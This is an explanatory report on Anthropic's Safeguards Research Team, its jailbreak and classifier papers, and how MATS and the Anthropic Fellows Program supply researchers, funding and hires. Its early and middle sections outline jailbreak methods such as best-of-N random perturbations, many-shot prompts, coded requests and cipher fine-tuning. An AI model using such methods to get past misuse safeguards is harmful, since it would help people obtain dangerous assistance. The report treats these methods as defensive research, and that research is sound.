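# Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and its work with MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program

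## The Safeguards Research Team, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program

In February 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, announced its Safeguards Research Team. The team works on preventing the misuse of AI models, especially through jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give harmful help it should refuse. Several papers associated with the team have lead authors who began the work as early-career researchers on one of two fellowships, MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program, with Anthropic staff as their mentors. MATS is an independent nonprofit that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established mentors. The Anthropic Fellows Program is Anthropic's own similar program, which funds outside researchers without employing them.

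### Jailbreaks and safeguard classifiers

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with producing a chemical weapon, and a jailbreak bypasses that training. Some jailbreaks flood the model with very long prompts, and others change the style of the request, for instance by capitalising letters at random. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research that launched the team, focuses mostly on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work across many harmful questions, so an attacker who finds one doesn't have to start again with each new question.

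A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. To build theirs, Anthropic's researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list of principles defining permitted and forbidden content. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. They then had Claude generate many prompts and answers of both kinds, translated some into other languages, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs on this material, along with a fixed set of harmless queries to keep them from blocking ordinary questions. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtained a harmful answer) fell from 86% to 4.4%, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

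Anthropic has since changed the design. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a version in which a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the main model's internal activations, screens all traffic. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already produced those activations. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage that reads the question and answer together, since an answer about "food flavorings" can look innocent until one sees that the user has set up the phrase as code for chemical reagents. The full system adds about 1% to the computation required.

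### The team in February 2025

Anthropic published the first Constitutional Classifiers work under the Safeguards Research Team's name on February 3, 2025, and introduced the team later that month. It named Mrinank Sharma as the team's leader and listed nine members: Scott Goodfriend, Erik Jones, Taesung Lee, Euan Ong, Alwin Peng, Ted Sumers, Meg Tong, Jerry Wei and Giulio Zhou.

Most of these people had just built the classifiers. The full paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), lists nine of the ten, all but Jones, among its 43 authors. It also lists Jesse Mu and Jorrit Kruthoff near the top, though they do not appear among the team's members. An author list is therefore a rough guide to who belonged to the team, and any count of "the team's papers" is also rough.

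Anthropic gave the team three main topics: jailbreak robustness, automated red teaming (using software, often another model, to search for attacks) and monitoring, both for misuse by people and for misaligned behaviour by the models themselves. *Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team* sorts the planned projects into four areas:

- defences, including Constitutional Classifiers and classifiers that draw on a model's internals;
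- the search for weaknesses, with many-shot jailbreaking, best-of-N jailbreaking and image jailbreaks as examples;
- monitoring of real-world use, to find kinds of misuse that nobody had foreseen;
- response, which covers rapid response to new jailbreaks and the writing of safety documentation.

The team worked close to Anthropic's larger Safeguards organisation, which builds the deployed protections and maintains the usage policies. Anthropic expected this to give the researchers quick feedback on whether their methods worked, and some experience of putting them into production. It also wrote that the team worked closely with the Anthropic Fellows Program and would run some projects through MATS. The connection with MATS had already produced papers on two of the planned topics, best-of-N jailbreaking and rapid response.

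### MATS

MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The program now calls its participants fellows, but this section uses the older term, scholars, to distinguish them from Anthropic's Fellows. Scholars join in cohorts and do full-time research for about ten weeks. Each joins a "stream", made up of one or more mentors and the people they supervise.

The summer 2024 cohort matters most for the team's history. That summer, MATS took on roughly 90 scholars with 40 mentors, its broadest selection of mentors up to then, and became an independent nonprofit corporation. MATS lists *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* among the cohort's research, naming two scholars, Sara Price and Aengus Lynch.

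*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes random small changes to a harmful request and resubmits it until one version works. All three lead authors, John Hughes, Price and Lynch, listed MATS as an affiliation. Hughes also listed Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company, and Lynch listed University College London. The paper came out in December, well after a ten-week summer phase would have ended.

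Such a gap is normal for this kind of project, because the ten-week main phase is often too short to complete one of this size. According to MATS's *Anthropic* stream page, scholars working with Anthropic mentors often receive funding and further mentorship afterward so that they can finish, and they usually produce a paper as first or joint first author.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) had a similar history. It proposes that a developer watch for new jailbreaks and train its defences on the first few examples, instead of trying to build a defence that nothing can break. The lead author, Alwin Peng, noted on the first page that the work started during MATS. By the time the paper appeared in November 2024, he was affiliated with Anthropic, and three months later he was listed as a member of the new team.

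Three people co-authored both papers. Ethan Perez was a researcher at Anthropic, where he had led work on red teaming, on debate between language models as a safety method, and on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave badly when a trigger appears in their input. Mrinank Sharma had been at Anthropic since 2023. His Oxford doctorate included statistical models of how well public-health measures slowed COVID-19, and he then studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Perez and Sharma were the senior advisers on *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Henry Sleight was a research manager at MATS, which also supplied the junior researchers on each project.

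MATS has since grown, and in 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. Its first autumn cohort ran from September 28 to December 4, mainly in Berkeley and London. MATS describes its field as AI alignment, security and governance, and the autumn cohort added tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organisations. Mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. The Safeguards Research Team was therefore one of several groups in the field that found new researchers through MATS.

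### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic announced its own programme in December 2024, within weeks of the two jailbreak papers, and gave the earlier collaborations as its reason. It reported that its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and that supporting technically able people in their first safety research, whatever their previous experience, had sped up its own work. Its examples included papers on many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers, and on whether image jailbreaks carry over from one model to another.

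Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 Fellows in the pilot. They would work full-time for six months with an Anthropic mentor on topics such as adversarial robustness, dangerous-capability evaluations and scalable oversight (the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors). Anthropic mainly wanted mid-career technical people but welcomed other applicants, and it aimed for every Fellow to finish with a first-author or joint first-author paper. Applications closed on January 20, 2025, and the first cohort was to start in mid-March.

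The format has since changed. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic set a four-month length, with a possible extension, and offered shared workspaces in Berkeley and London. By late 2026 it was accepting applications on a rolling basis, with an October 18 deadline for the January 2027 cohort. Anthropic reported more than 200 Fellows since early 2025.

The programme's subject matter has widened too. USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, advertised five tracks to its students: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy at the Anthropic Institute. At least two of these, systems and reinforcement learning, are not safety subjects by name, so the programme's overall size is a poor guide to how many Fellows work on jailbreaks.

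The two fellowships are now fairly similar for participants, who work full-time under a mentor for some months and hope to produce a paper. They differ in who runs them and who can mentor. Anthropic's researchers form one of many streams at MATS, where a scholar may also have a mentor from a rival laboratory or a small nonprofit. An Anthropic Fellow works on Anthropic's priorities with an Anthropic mentor. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, helps run the Anthropic programme by managing applications, interviews and the Berkeley workspace. It also has its own Astra Fellowship, a similar programme in which new researchers work with established ones.

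### The order of events

The index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, together with the papers themselves, fixes most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Anthropic publishes *Many-shot Jailbreaking* |
| Summer 2024 | Price and Lynch take part in MATS |
| November 2024 | Peng and colleagues publish *Rapid Response* |
| December 2024 | Hughes and colleagues publish *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*; Anthropic announces the Fellows Program |
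| February 2025 | Anthropic publishes *Constitutional Classifiers* and introduces the Safeguards Research Team |
| March 2025 | Planned start of the first Fellows cohort |
| February 2026 | Sharma leaves Anthropic |

Although *Rapid Response* and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the two best-known mentored papers, are not strictly the work of the Safeguards Research Team, which did not yet exist under that name, they belong to it because people who wrote or supervised them later became members and because Anthropic adopted them. In a March 2025 job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Safeguards*, Anthropic pointed applicants to five papers from 2024, including these two, as a simple overview of the team's topics. It seems reasonable to follow Anthropic and count earlier work by future members as the team's, though this raises the share of MATS papers in the total.

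Anthropic's current page about the Fellows Program credits "an Anthropic fellow" with a method for rapid response to new jailbreaks, and places the work a year before a project on flaws in blockchain contracts. The description fits the paper by Peng and colleagues. If Anthropic means that paper, the label is wrong, or at least imprecise, because the paper came out a month before Anthropic announced the programme and four months before the first cohort was due to start. MATS should get the credit for the jailbreak project's beginnings.

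### Leadership since February 2026

Sharma left Anthropic on February 9, 2026, the day he shared a long letter to colleagues on X, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, reports that he had led the team since its formation. Sharma wrote that he wanted work that better reflected his values, and described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Semafor, in *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), interpreted that remark as being about the safety team.

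It is much less clear who leads the team now, or whether it still exists as a single unit. Its name had started to change before Sharma left. In August 2025 Anthropic readvertised the same job with nearly the same description, but the new advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Safeguards*, placed the work in a "Robustness Team" within Alignment Science, the company's alignment research group. Press reports in February 2026 still called Sharma the head of the Safeguards Research Team, so both names may have been in use at once.

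Other Anthropic teams have since taken up related work. In April 2026 Anthropic was recruiting for Safeguards Labs, a small new research team that prototypes ways to detect misuse and malicious accounts, according to Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*. A separate Safeguards ML team researches automated red teaming and adversarial robustness, according to Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025), and Anthropic was still advertising for it in August 2026. Neither advertisement names the team's head.

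Perez comes closest to providing continuity. In late 2026 MATS described him as the leader of an Anthropic team that works on adversarial robustness and AI control (methods for preventing disaster even when a model is trying to defeat its safeguards). He is one of eleven mentors in the Anthropic stream, and the other mentors include none of the ten people Anthropic named in February 2025. At least one of those ten people, Peng, has mentored in the Fellows Program, supervising the blockchain project with Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in attacks on machine-learning systems. The most likely reading is that the team's original agenda is now spread over several groups, with Perez's the closest match for the jailbreak research, but this is an inference from job advertisements and a mentor's biography.

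## How a mentored project is chosen, paid for and supervised

A mentored project usually begins with a list of ideas from Anthropic researchers. An applicant has to be accepted, find a mentor, choose a question and, often, get an extension. If the project goes well, it ends with a paper whose lead authors came from outside the company.

### Selection and matching

At MATS, mentors have traditionally picked their own scholars. In 2025 MATS asked candidates to fill in a general application and then apply to particular mentors, who each reviewed applications independently. Mentors judged candidates mostly on their answers to questions the mentors had set and on any relevant research experience. MATS warned that some of the questions were quite hard, and that one strong application could be better than several moderate ones.

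MATS's *Aligning Language Models* describes one mentor's stream in 2024. Applicants had to answer 12 short questions, with seven more optional, and then take a coding test of up to 90 minutes. The mentor also asked applicants how likely they were to want to keep working together full-time after the two months of MATS, and only wanted applications from people who put the chance at 25% or more.

According to MATS, candidates now apply to all the mentors in Anthropic's stream with a single application, and the mentors often supervise projects together. The mentors pitch projects in a session at the start, and scholars then have about a week to try some out. In 2025, when the stream also included mentors from OpenAI, scholars could also pitch their own ideas, according to MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*. The 2026 version lists best-of-N jailbreaking and constitutional classifiers as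 examples of the stream's work on robustness.

The Anthropic Fellows Program matches people in much the same way. Mentors pitch projects, and Fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. For the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic checked references, gave technical assessments and interviews, and held a research discussion with each candidate. It required fluent Python but no PhD, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning. It did not sponsor visas, so Fellows needed the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada.

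In both programs, mentors provide most of the ideas, so a newcomer can do most of the work on a paper and be its first author without having come up with the research question.

### Who did what on three jailbreak papers

According to the contribution statement in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, John Hughes, Sara Price and Aengus Lynch led the project and its experiments together. Hughes wrote the initial proposal, led the work on forecasting the attack's success from fewer attempts, and found that the attack also worked on models that take images or audio. Price led development of the software for running those models and ran many of the experiments on why random changes to a request helped. Lynch led the work on text changes and on combining the attack with other jailbreaks.

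Ethan Perez advised the project during its first half. Mrinank Sharma was the main supervisor in the second half and did much of the writing. Erik Jones of Anthropic and Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford helped analyse how success grew with the number of attempts, and Henry Sleight of MATS gave management support. One practical advantage of having mentors who work together is that a project can change its main adviser halfway through and still finish, as this one did.

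Hughes's proposal suggests that the scholars did more than carry out an assigned task, though the original idea may have come from a mentor. Hughes also had more experience than a typical beginner, having run a workshop on good engineering practice for MATS scholars earlier in 2024. Some of them told MATS that it proved useful later.

Hughes had also been joint lead author of *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to stop a model from helping with a single forbidden task, making a bomb. The project came out of Constellation's Astra Fellowship. According to the paper, Perez led the research direction at the start. Tony Wang, a researcher at MIT, then scoped and led the project and wrote the prompts for its safeguard classifier. Hughes led the automated attacks and the fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), while Sleight helped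 with logistics and the rubric for judging answers.

*Rapid Response* had a much smaller group of one lead author, Alwin Peng, and four co-authors. They could take their six kinds of attack from published work, using an existing software toolkit, and adapt an open safeguard classifier instead of building one, which probably made the project manageable for one main researcher. Ted Sumers, who later joined the Safeguards Research Team, gave feedback on the project's direction.

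Perez, Sharma and Sleight worked on all three papers, and six people worked on both *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and the bomb-making study. So in 2024, MATS and Astra were more like two ways of supporting people in one network of collaborators than separate sources of research.

### Supervision between meetings

Scholars in the Anthropic stream meet their mentors weekly, and some project groups also meet daily without their mentors. Each project has a primary mentor, who makes the main decisions at key milestones and is the default person to ask for advice. Co-mentors join meetings as needed. Anthropic originally promised participants in the Fellows Program weekly research meetings too, with discussion on Slack in between. Since Fellows work 40 hours a week, they have to make most day-to-day decisions on their own or with one another.

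MATS also gives every scholar access to a research manager, who helps with planning, deadlines and writing, and sometimes discusses technical ideas with them. According to MATS, scholars usually define their project with their mentor in the early weeks, then revise a research plan while checking in with both mentor and manager. They present a poster at a symposium near the end of the program.

The best evidence on how well this works is fairly old. It comes from a MATS retrospective on an extension that ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024, for scholars who had finished the ten-week programme. Fifty applied and 36 were accepted. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a research plan that reviewers rated highly, and independent funding, generally from the grantmakers Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. Sixteen scholars answered a survey near the end, and 18 took part in a follow-up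 about five months later.

Scholars largely found research management very helpful, and more so than during the main programme. MATS attributed much of the difference to mentors being less involved by then and to scholars being expected to work more independently. Former participants advised their successors to plan for a mentor's absence. Some junior scholars, however, didn't know what to ask a manager for. In one case, new scholars set out to extend a former scholar's research without knowing that person, and MATS thought an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

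Around 75% of the extension scholars published their research in some form, such as a paper, blog post or code. MATS also reports that 57% had a conference or peer-reviewed paper, but describes this once as a share of those who published and once as a share of the whole cohort. In the first case, only about 43% of the cohort had such a paper. Neither figure is very precise, because at most half the cohort answered each survey and successful scholars may have been more willing to answer.

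The career results were mixed. MATS found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to join a frontier laboratory and then did so, and three of the 18 people in the follow-up had no job. Still, many scholars told MATS that the extension was often the only phase in which they produced work others could read and judge. Price called the extension the most valuable part of MATS because it left more room to explore independently and collaborate with people in other streams.

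MATS has since lengthened the extension, which by 2025 lasted six to twelve months. It chose participants largely on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their research plan. Anthropic reported in its advertisement for the May and July 2026 cohorts that over 80% of earlier Fellows had produced papers. By late 2026 it reported that over 65% of Fellows had published work. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a Fellow can produce a paper without having published it yet, and the later figure may include people who had only recently finished.

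### Who pays

The acknowledgements in the three 2024 papers name an assortment of funders:

- For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, MATS funded Price for part of the project, Anthropic gave computing credits and funding to all three lead authors, and Open Philanthropy paid for computing. Hughes also thanked Speechmatics for its support over the years.
- For *Rapid Response*, Peng received funding from MATS, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic.
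- For the bomb-making study, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, supported Wang, while Anthropic and Speechmatics supported Hughes. Further funding came from Open Philanthropy, Anthropic, FAR AI (a nonprofit that does AI safety research) and the access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for outside researchers.

FAR AI staff also helped with the practical side of computing on the first two projects. None of the papers gives amounts, so it is unclear who paid the most. But Anthropic contributed to all three, so the MATS scholars' projects were not financially independent of Anthropic, even though MATS is an independent organisation.

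Computing was an expense for this research. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* tested up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 harmful requests, which could take up to 1.59 million calls to a single model, although the attack stopped early whenever it succeeded. Wang and colleagues capped an attacker's spending on model queries at $2,000 and left some combinations of attack and defence untested because of the computing required. People's time was also scarce: the authors judged answers themselves and looked at only a sample of the most suspicious ones.

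Both fellowships now offer a more standard package. The table gives MATS's terms for autumn 2026 and Anthropic's for the Fellows who started in May and July 2026.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|
| Main phase | 10 weeks | 4 months |
| Stipend | $5,000 a month | $3,850 a week in the US, £2,310 in the UK or C$4,300 in Canada |
| Computing budget | $8,000 a month | About $15,000 a month |
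| Other support | Housing, meals and travel | Benefits and a shared workspace |

Fellows in the United States receive a stipend of about $16,700 a month. This is more than three times what MATS pays in cash, though MATS also provides free housing in Berkeley or London, which makes up part of the difference. Anthropic's funding has increased since the pilot, when it offered $2,100 a week and about $10,000 a month for all research costs, including computing and data from human participants. A Fellow can now spend roughly $60,000 on computing over four months.

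### Public models and public papers

The main constraint on these projects is access. When the program launched in 2024, Anthropic specified that all Fellows' research would use open-source models and public APIs, which let any customer send requests to a company's model. Under the slightly looser 2026 terms, Fellows "primarily" use external infrastructure.

Having only public access to a model is a fairly small limitation for research on attacks. The Best-of-N attack only requires sending requests and reading the answers, so an outside researcher can test it under the same conditions a real attacker would face. But public access was not always enough. "Best-of-N Jailbreaking", by Hughes and colleagues, thanks two people for access to OpenAI's voice API and help with the engineering.

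One of the attacks Wang and colleagues used requires log-probabilities, which indicate how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. Among publicly accessible frontier models, only OpenAI's provided them, so the researchers concentrated on defending OpenAI's models and could not run that attack on Claude, even though three of the authors worked at Anthropic. They left attackers with full access to a model's weights to future work.

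Defences are harder to study from outside an AI company. Peng and colleagues put an open safeguard classifier in front of GPT-4o and two open models, retrained the classifier on a few examples of each jailbreak, and measured how many new attacks still got through. This is a good way to compare retraining methods, but it can't show how soon a company would notice a new jailbreak among millions of conversations or could safely release an updated classifier. Peng and colleagues assumed that someone could identify successful jailbreaks after the fact, and they named quick detection and updates as conditions that AI companies are well placed to influence.

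They had a similar difficulty with wrongful refusals, which rose only slightly on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers had also used WildChat queries in the retraining, and they acknowledged that part of this result probably came from the classifier adapting to that collection. Anthropic could measure wrongful refusals on Claude's own traffic.

Monitoring real-world use for unforeseen misuse seems to be the area of the Safeguards Research Team's original plan least suited to a fellowship on these terms, because the evidence is users' conversations. Classifiers that use a model's internal activations are partly suited, since a Fellow can develop the method on an open model, but Anthropic's staff would have to train and test the version for Claude. Because the goal is a public paper, Fellows are also probably more likely to work on a new attack or benchmark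 than on the long, repetitive job of keeping one defence up to date.

Anthropic does give some temporary researchers more access. An October 2026 advertisement, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, offers specialists in fields such as philosophy, economics and law a separate four-month fellowship with the use of internal evaluation tools. In November Anthropic opened applications for a round of its Residency, in which established technical leaders work with frontier models for six weeks to six months, at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The potential mentors include Perez, who now heads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. So the restriction on Fellows is at least partly policy, and Anthropic could presumably relax it for a safeguards project that needed internal data.

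## How many of the team's papers came from the programmes, and who was hired

Members of the Safeguards Research Team wrote at least eight papers on jailbreaks and misuse between November 2024 and May 2026. Five began in a fellowship (four in MATS and one in Astra), and Anthropic employees led the other three. None came from the Anthropic Fellows Program. These proportions depend heavily on which papers count as the team's, and the records of who belonged to which programme are sometimes inconsistent.

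### The counting rule and the papers

A paper counts here as the team's if it came out in 2024 or later, concerns jailbreaks or safeguards against misuse, and was written or co-written by at least one of the ten people Anthropic named when it introduced the team. It is a mentored paper if at least one lead author did or began the work in MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program or a similar fellowship. It is a staff paper if Anthropic employees led it, even if some had been through a fellowship earlier.

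The 2024 papers by Peng and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Hughes and colleagues all meet the test for mentored papers. So do *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra and colleagues, 2025) and *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026). The Youstra paper is about customers who use a company's fine-tuning service to teach a model a secret code.

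The staff papers are *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues), its successor *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Paper | Date | Lead authors | Programme | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rapid Response* | November 2024 | Alwin Peng | MATS | Mentored |
| *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* | December 2024 | Tony Wang, John Hughes | Astra | Mentored |
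| *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* | December 2024 | John Hughes, Sara Price, Aengus Lynch | MATS | Mentored |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | January 2025 | Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong, Jesse Mu, Jerry Wei, Jorrit Kruthoff, Scott Goodfriend, Euan Ong | None | Staff |
| *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* | August 2025 | Jack Youstra | MATS | Mentored |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | January 2026 | Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei | None | Staff |
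| *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities* | January 2026 | Jackson Kaunismaa | MATS | Mentored |
| *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* | May 2026 | Daniel Zhu | None | Staff |

The list is probably incomplete. There is a good case for adding two more papers from 2024, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* and a study of whether image jailbreaks transfer between models. Anthropic mentioned both lines of work when it introduced the team, and it had earlier cited both papers as collaborations with outsiders. But outside collaborators are not necessarily on a fellowship, so it is unclear how to classify these papers.

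### How the total depends on the rule

| Papers counted | Mentored | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The eight in the table | 5 | 8 |
| Those eight plus the two unclassified papers from 2024 | 5 to 7 | 10 |
| Only those from 2025 onward | 2 | 5 |
| Only those with the team's name under the authors | 0 | 1 |
| The eight plus a Fellows project on blockchain contracts | 6 | 9 |
| The eight, with any former scholar as a lead author making a paper "mentored" | 7 | 8 |

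Counting from 2025 is arguably fairest to the team, since Anthropic hadn't yet announced it when the earlier papers came out. On that count, mentored papers are a minority. But Anthropic used two of the 2024 papers to show job applicants what the team worked on, which is a reason to include that year. Requiring the team's name on the first page is too strict to be useful, because only *Constitutional Classifiers* has it. On the later staff papers, the affiliation is just Anthropic.

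The blockchain project is the main borderline case from the Fellows Program. It concerns AI agents that find and exploit flaws in financial software, which is a kind of misuse, but it is not in the table because it is about what the agents can do rather than about jailbreaks or safeguards. Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian did the project as Fellows, mentored by Nicholas Carlini and Peng, according to Anthropic's advertisement for the 2026 cohorts.

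The count is highest, at seven of eight papers, if we ignore when someone was on a fellowship. Tong and Cunningham were both MATS scholars in 2023, and each was later a joint lead author of a classifier paper. Counting those papers as mentored seems too generous to MATS, because the two did that work more than a year later, as Anthropic employees in large groups. The higher count does show how much people who came through MATS contributed to the team's staff papers.

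These counts don't measure effort. *Rapid Response* has five authors, while *Constitutional Classifiers* has 43 and its successor has 29. For the first classifier paper, Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering rewards of up to $15,000. Even if fellowships account for most of the team's papers, they probably account for a much smaller share of its work.

### Where the records disagree

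First-page affiliations don't reliably show where a project began. On *Rapid Response*, only a footnote connects Peng with MATS. The cipher paper's first page lists independent, Constellation and Anthropic as affiliations, but not MATS. According to its acknowledgements, Youstra and a second scholar began the project in MATS, with Sharma as their mentor, and continued it in the MATS extension. The bomb-making study does list MATS on its first page, but as the affiliation of Henry Sleight, who worked there as a research manager. The project came out of Astra.

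The cipher project also shows that the distinction between a scholar and an employee can be unclear. MATS paid Youstra and the second scholar a stipend for the first 12 weeks, then both continued as Anthropic contractors. Open Philanthropy paid for the computing until Anthropic took over in January 2025. By the end Anthropic was paying for nearly everything, but the paper still counts as mentored because the work began in MATS.

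MATS's page for *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by Hughes, Price and colleagues, lists only Price and Lynch as MATS fellows, but the paper lists a MATS affiliation for all three lead authors, including Hughes. Hughes had run a workshop for MATS scholars earlier that year, so he may have been connected with MATS without being a scholar in that cohort. The paper counts as mentored either way, because Price and Lynch were fellows.

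A more important disagreement concerns the rapid-response method, which Anthropic credits to "an Anthropic fellow". Anthropic is apparently referring to *Rapid Response*, but that paper predates the Fellows Program. Anthropic describes the method as a key component of its safeguards under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of deployment and security protections that it applies to its more dangerous models.

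Other records support that reading. The rapid response section of Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites Peng and colleagues and describes their method, and MATS's page for their paper names Peng as a MATS fellow. A Fellow could have done later, unpublished work on ASL-3 jailbreaks, but the first cohort was only due to choose projects in March 2025, which left very little time for that work to become a key part of the safeguards Anthropic activated that May.

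The simplest explanation is that someone at Anthropic used "fellow" loosely, which is easy to do now that MATS also calls its participants fellows. Either way, the table already lists the paper under MATS, so adding it under the Fellows Program would count it twice.

### From fellowship to staff

Peng is the clearest case of someone moving from a fellowship to the team, and was already at Anthropic when *Rapid Response* came out. Both classifier papers list Peng as a core contributor, and Peng was mentoring Fellows within about a year of publishing a first paper with the group.

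Hughes took longer to join Anthropic. His affiliation on the December 2024 bomb-making study was still Speechmatics, but Kaunismaa and colleagues list him at Anthropic in January 2026. He is a co-author of that paper, which a newer MATS scholar led.

Price has probably joined too. In its advertisement for the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic promised Fellows mentorship from its own researchers and named Price among the potential mentors. This is weaker evidence than an affiliation on a paper, because the programme has also used some outside mentors.

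Two other members of staff came from earlier MATS cohorts:

- Meg Tong was a MATS fellow on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, from October 2023, according to MATS. Sharma was its first author and Perez its last, so the three had worked together for over a year before *Constitutional Classifiers*.
- Hoagy Cunningham was a MATS fellow on a September 2023 paper about sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable features inside a language model. That isn't jailbreak research, but it is fairly close to the part of *Constitutional Classifiers++* that uses a model's internal activations.

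At least two of the ten people Anthropic named in February 2025, Peng and Tong, had been MATS scholars. There could be more, because MATS's research pages identify people only through papers. Appearing on those pages also doesn't prove that someone was a MATS scholar. Xuchan Bao co-wrote the May 2026 staff paper and a 2025 paper that MATS lists, but MATS names a different author as its fellow.

Eight people led the mentored papers, including the second scholar on the cipher project. Peng and Hughes went on to work at Anthropic, and Price very likely did. Youstra and the second scholar worked there as contractors, and it is unclear whether either became an employee. The same is true of Lynch, Wang and Kaunismaa. Three out of eight would be a high rate for one employer, but the count excludes scholars whose projects with the same mentors never became papers.

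### Anthropic's publication and hiring figures

When Anthropic advertised the 2026 cohorts, it reported the publication figure of over 80% and said that over 40% of Fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. By late 2026, more than 200 Fellows had taken part, and Anthropic reported that the publication figure was over 65% and that over 35% of Fellows had joined the company to work full-time on AI safety.

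People sometimes give the earlier figures as results for the first cohort alone. Built In, a technology jobs site, does this with the 80% in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, but Anthropic's own wording was "previous cohorts". If the figures do describe only the first cohort, for which Anthropic had planned 10 to 15 Fellows, "over 80%" would mean at least 9 to 13 people and "over 40%" at least 5 to 7.

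The two hiring figures also measure different things, since people can turn down an offer, so the drop from 40% to 35% doesn't show that Anthropic became less keen to hire Fellows. The number of people hired has surely grown a great deal, since 35% of 200 would be 70. The real number could be somewhat lower, because the percentage covers only past cohorts and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 200 were in them.

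Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said in August 2025 that the Fellows Program was probably the company's main recruiting route for safety roles, alongside MATS. Hubinger often thought of such programmes as useful mainly for training their participants, but had also been impressed by the quality of the research. Only the first round of Fellows had produced results by then, but the later figures are consistent with Hubinger's description.

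The figures can't measure how much difference the fellowship makes. Anthropic looks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time job there and screens them before they start, so some of the people it hires afterward might have got a job by applying directly. Working with someone for several months is also a much better test than an interview, which would be a good reason for Anthropic to run the programme even if Fellows learned nothing from it. Anthropic doesn't break its figures down by subject, so it's unclear from them how many Fellows went on to work on jailbreaks.

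### The argument about "safetywashing"

Hubinger's recommendation started an argument online. One critic replied that two papers from the latest round of Fellows weren't really about AI safety, and advised applicants to make sure they wouldn't end up on a similar project.

The first was *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, on how models sometimes do worse at a problem when they reason about it for longer. It includes a test related to self-preservation, but the critic thought most of the paper had little to do with safety. The second, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, presents a way to train models without human-labelled answers. The critic considered this one of the most useful research topics for making AI more capable.

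Some people defend the second paper as scalable oversight, since humans may be unable to label answers for models that know more than they do. The critic didn't accept this, because the method favours answers that are consistent with one another, and a model with bad values could be just as consistent as one with good values.

A defender of the programme estimated that about a sixth of the projects had ended up not primarily about safety and that another sixth were useful for both safety and capabilities. They thought this was a good ratio, since research often departs from its plan. They said the work on inverse scaling belonged to a line of research with a long connection to safety, and that it would make little sense for Fellows to spend months on it, find something interesting and then not publish. They also argued that the world invests roughly 30 times as much in AI capabilities as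 in safety, so an occasional contribution to capabilities from a safety programme wouldn't matter much.

This is a reasonable defence of the research, but a weaker defence of the advertising. As another participant pointed out, applicants to an AI safety programme would want to know beforehand that one project in six might not be about safety.

The discussion then turned to whether this was "safetywashing", a term modelled on greenwashing. Much of the disagreement was about whether the word implies intent to deceive. Defenders took it as a personal attack on researchers whom some of them knew and believed to be sincere. They argued that if the papers didn't help with safety, the simplest explanation was an honest mistake, and that if something worse were going on, they would expect somebody to leave and speak out.

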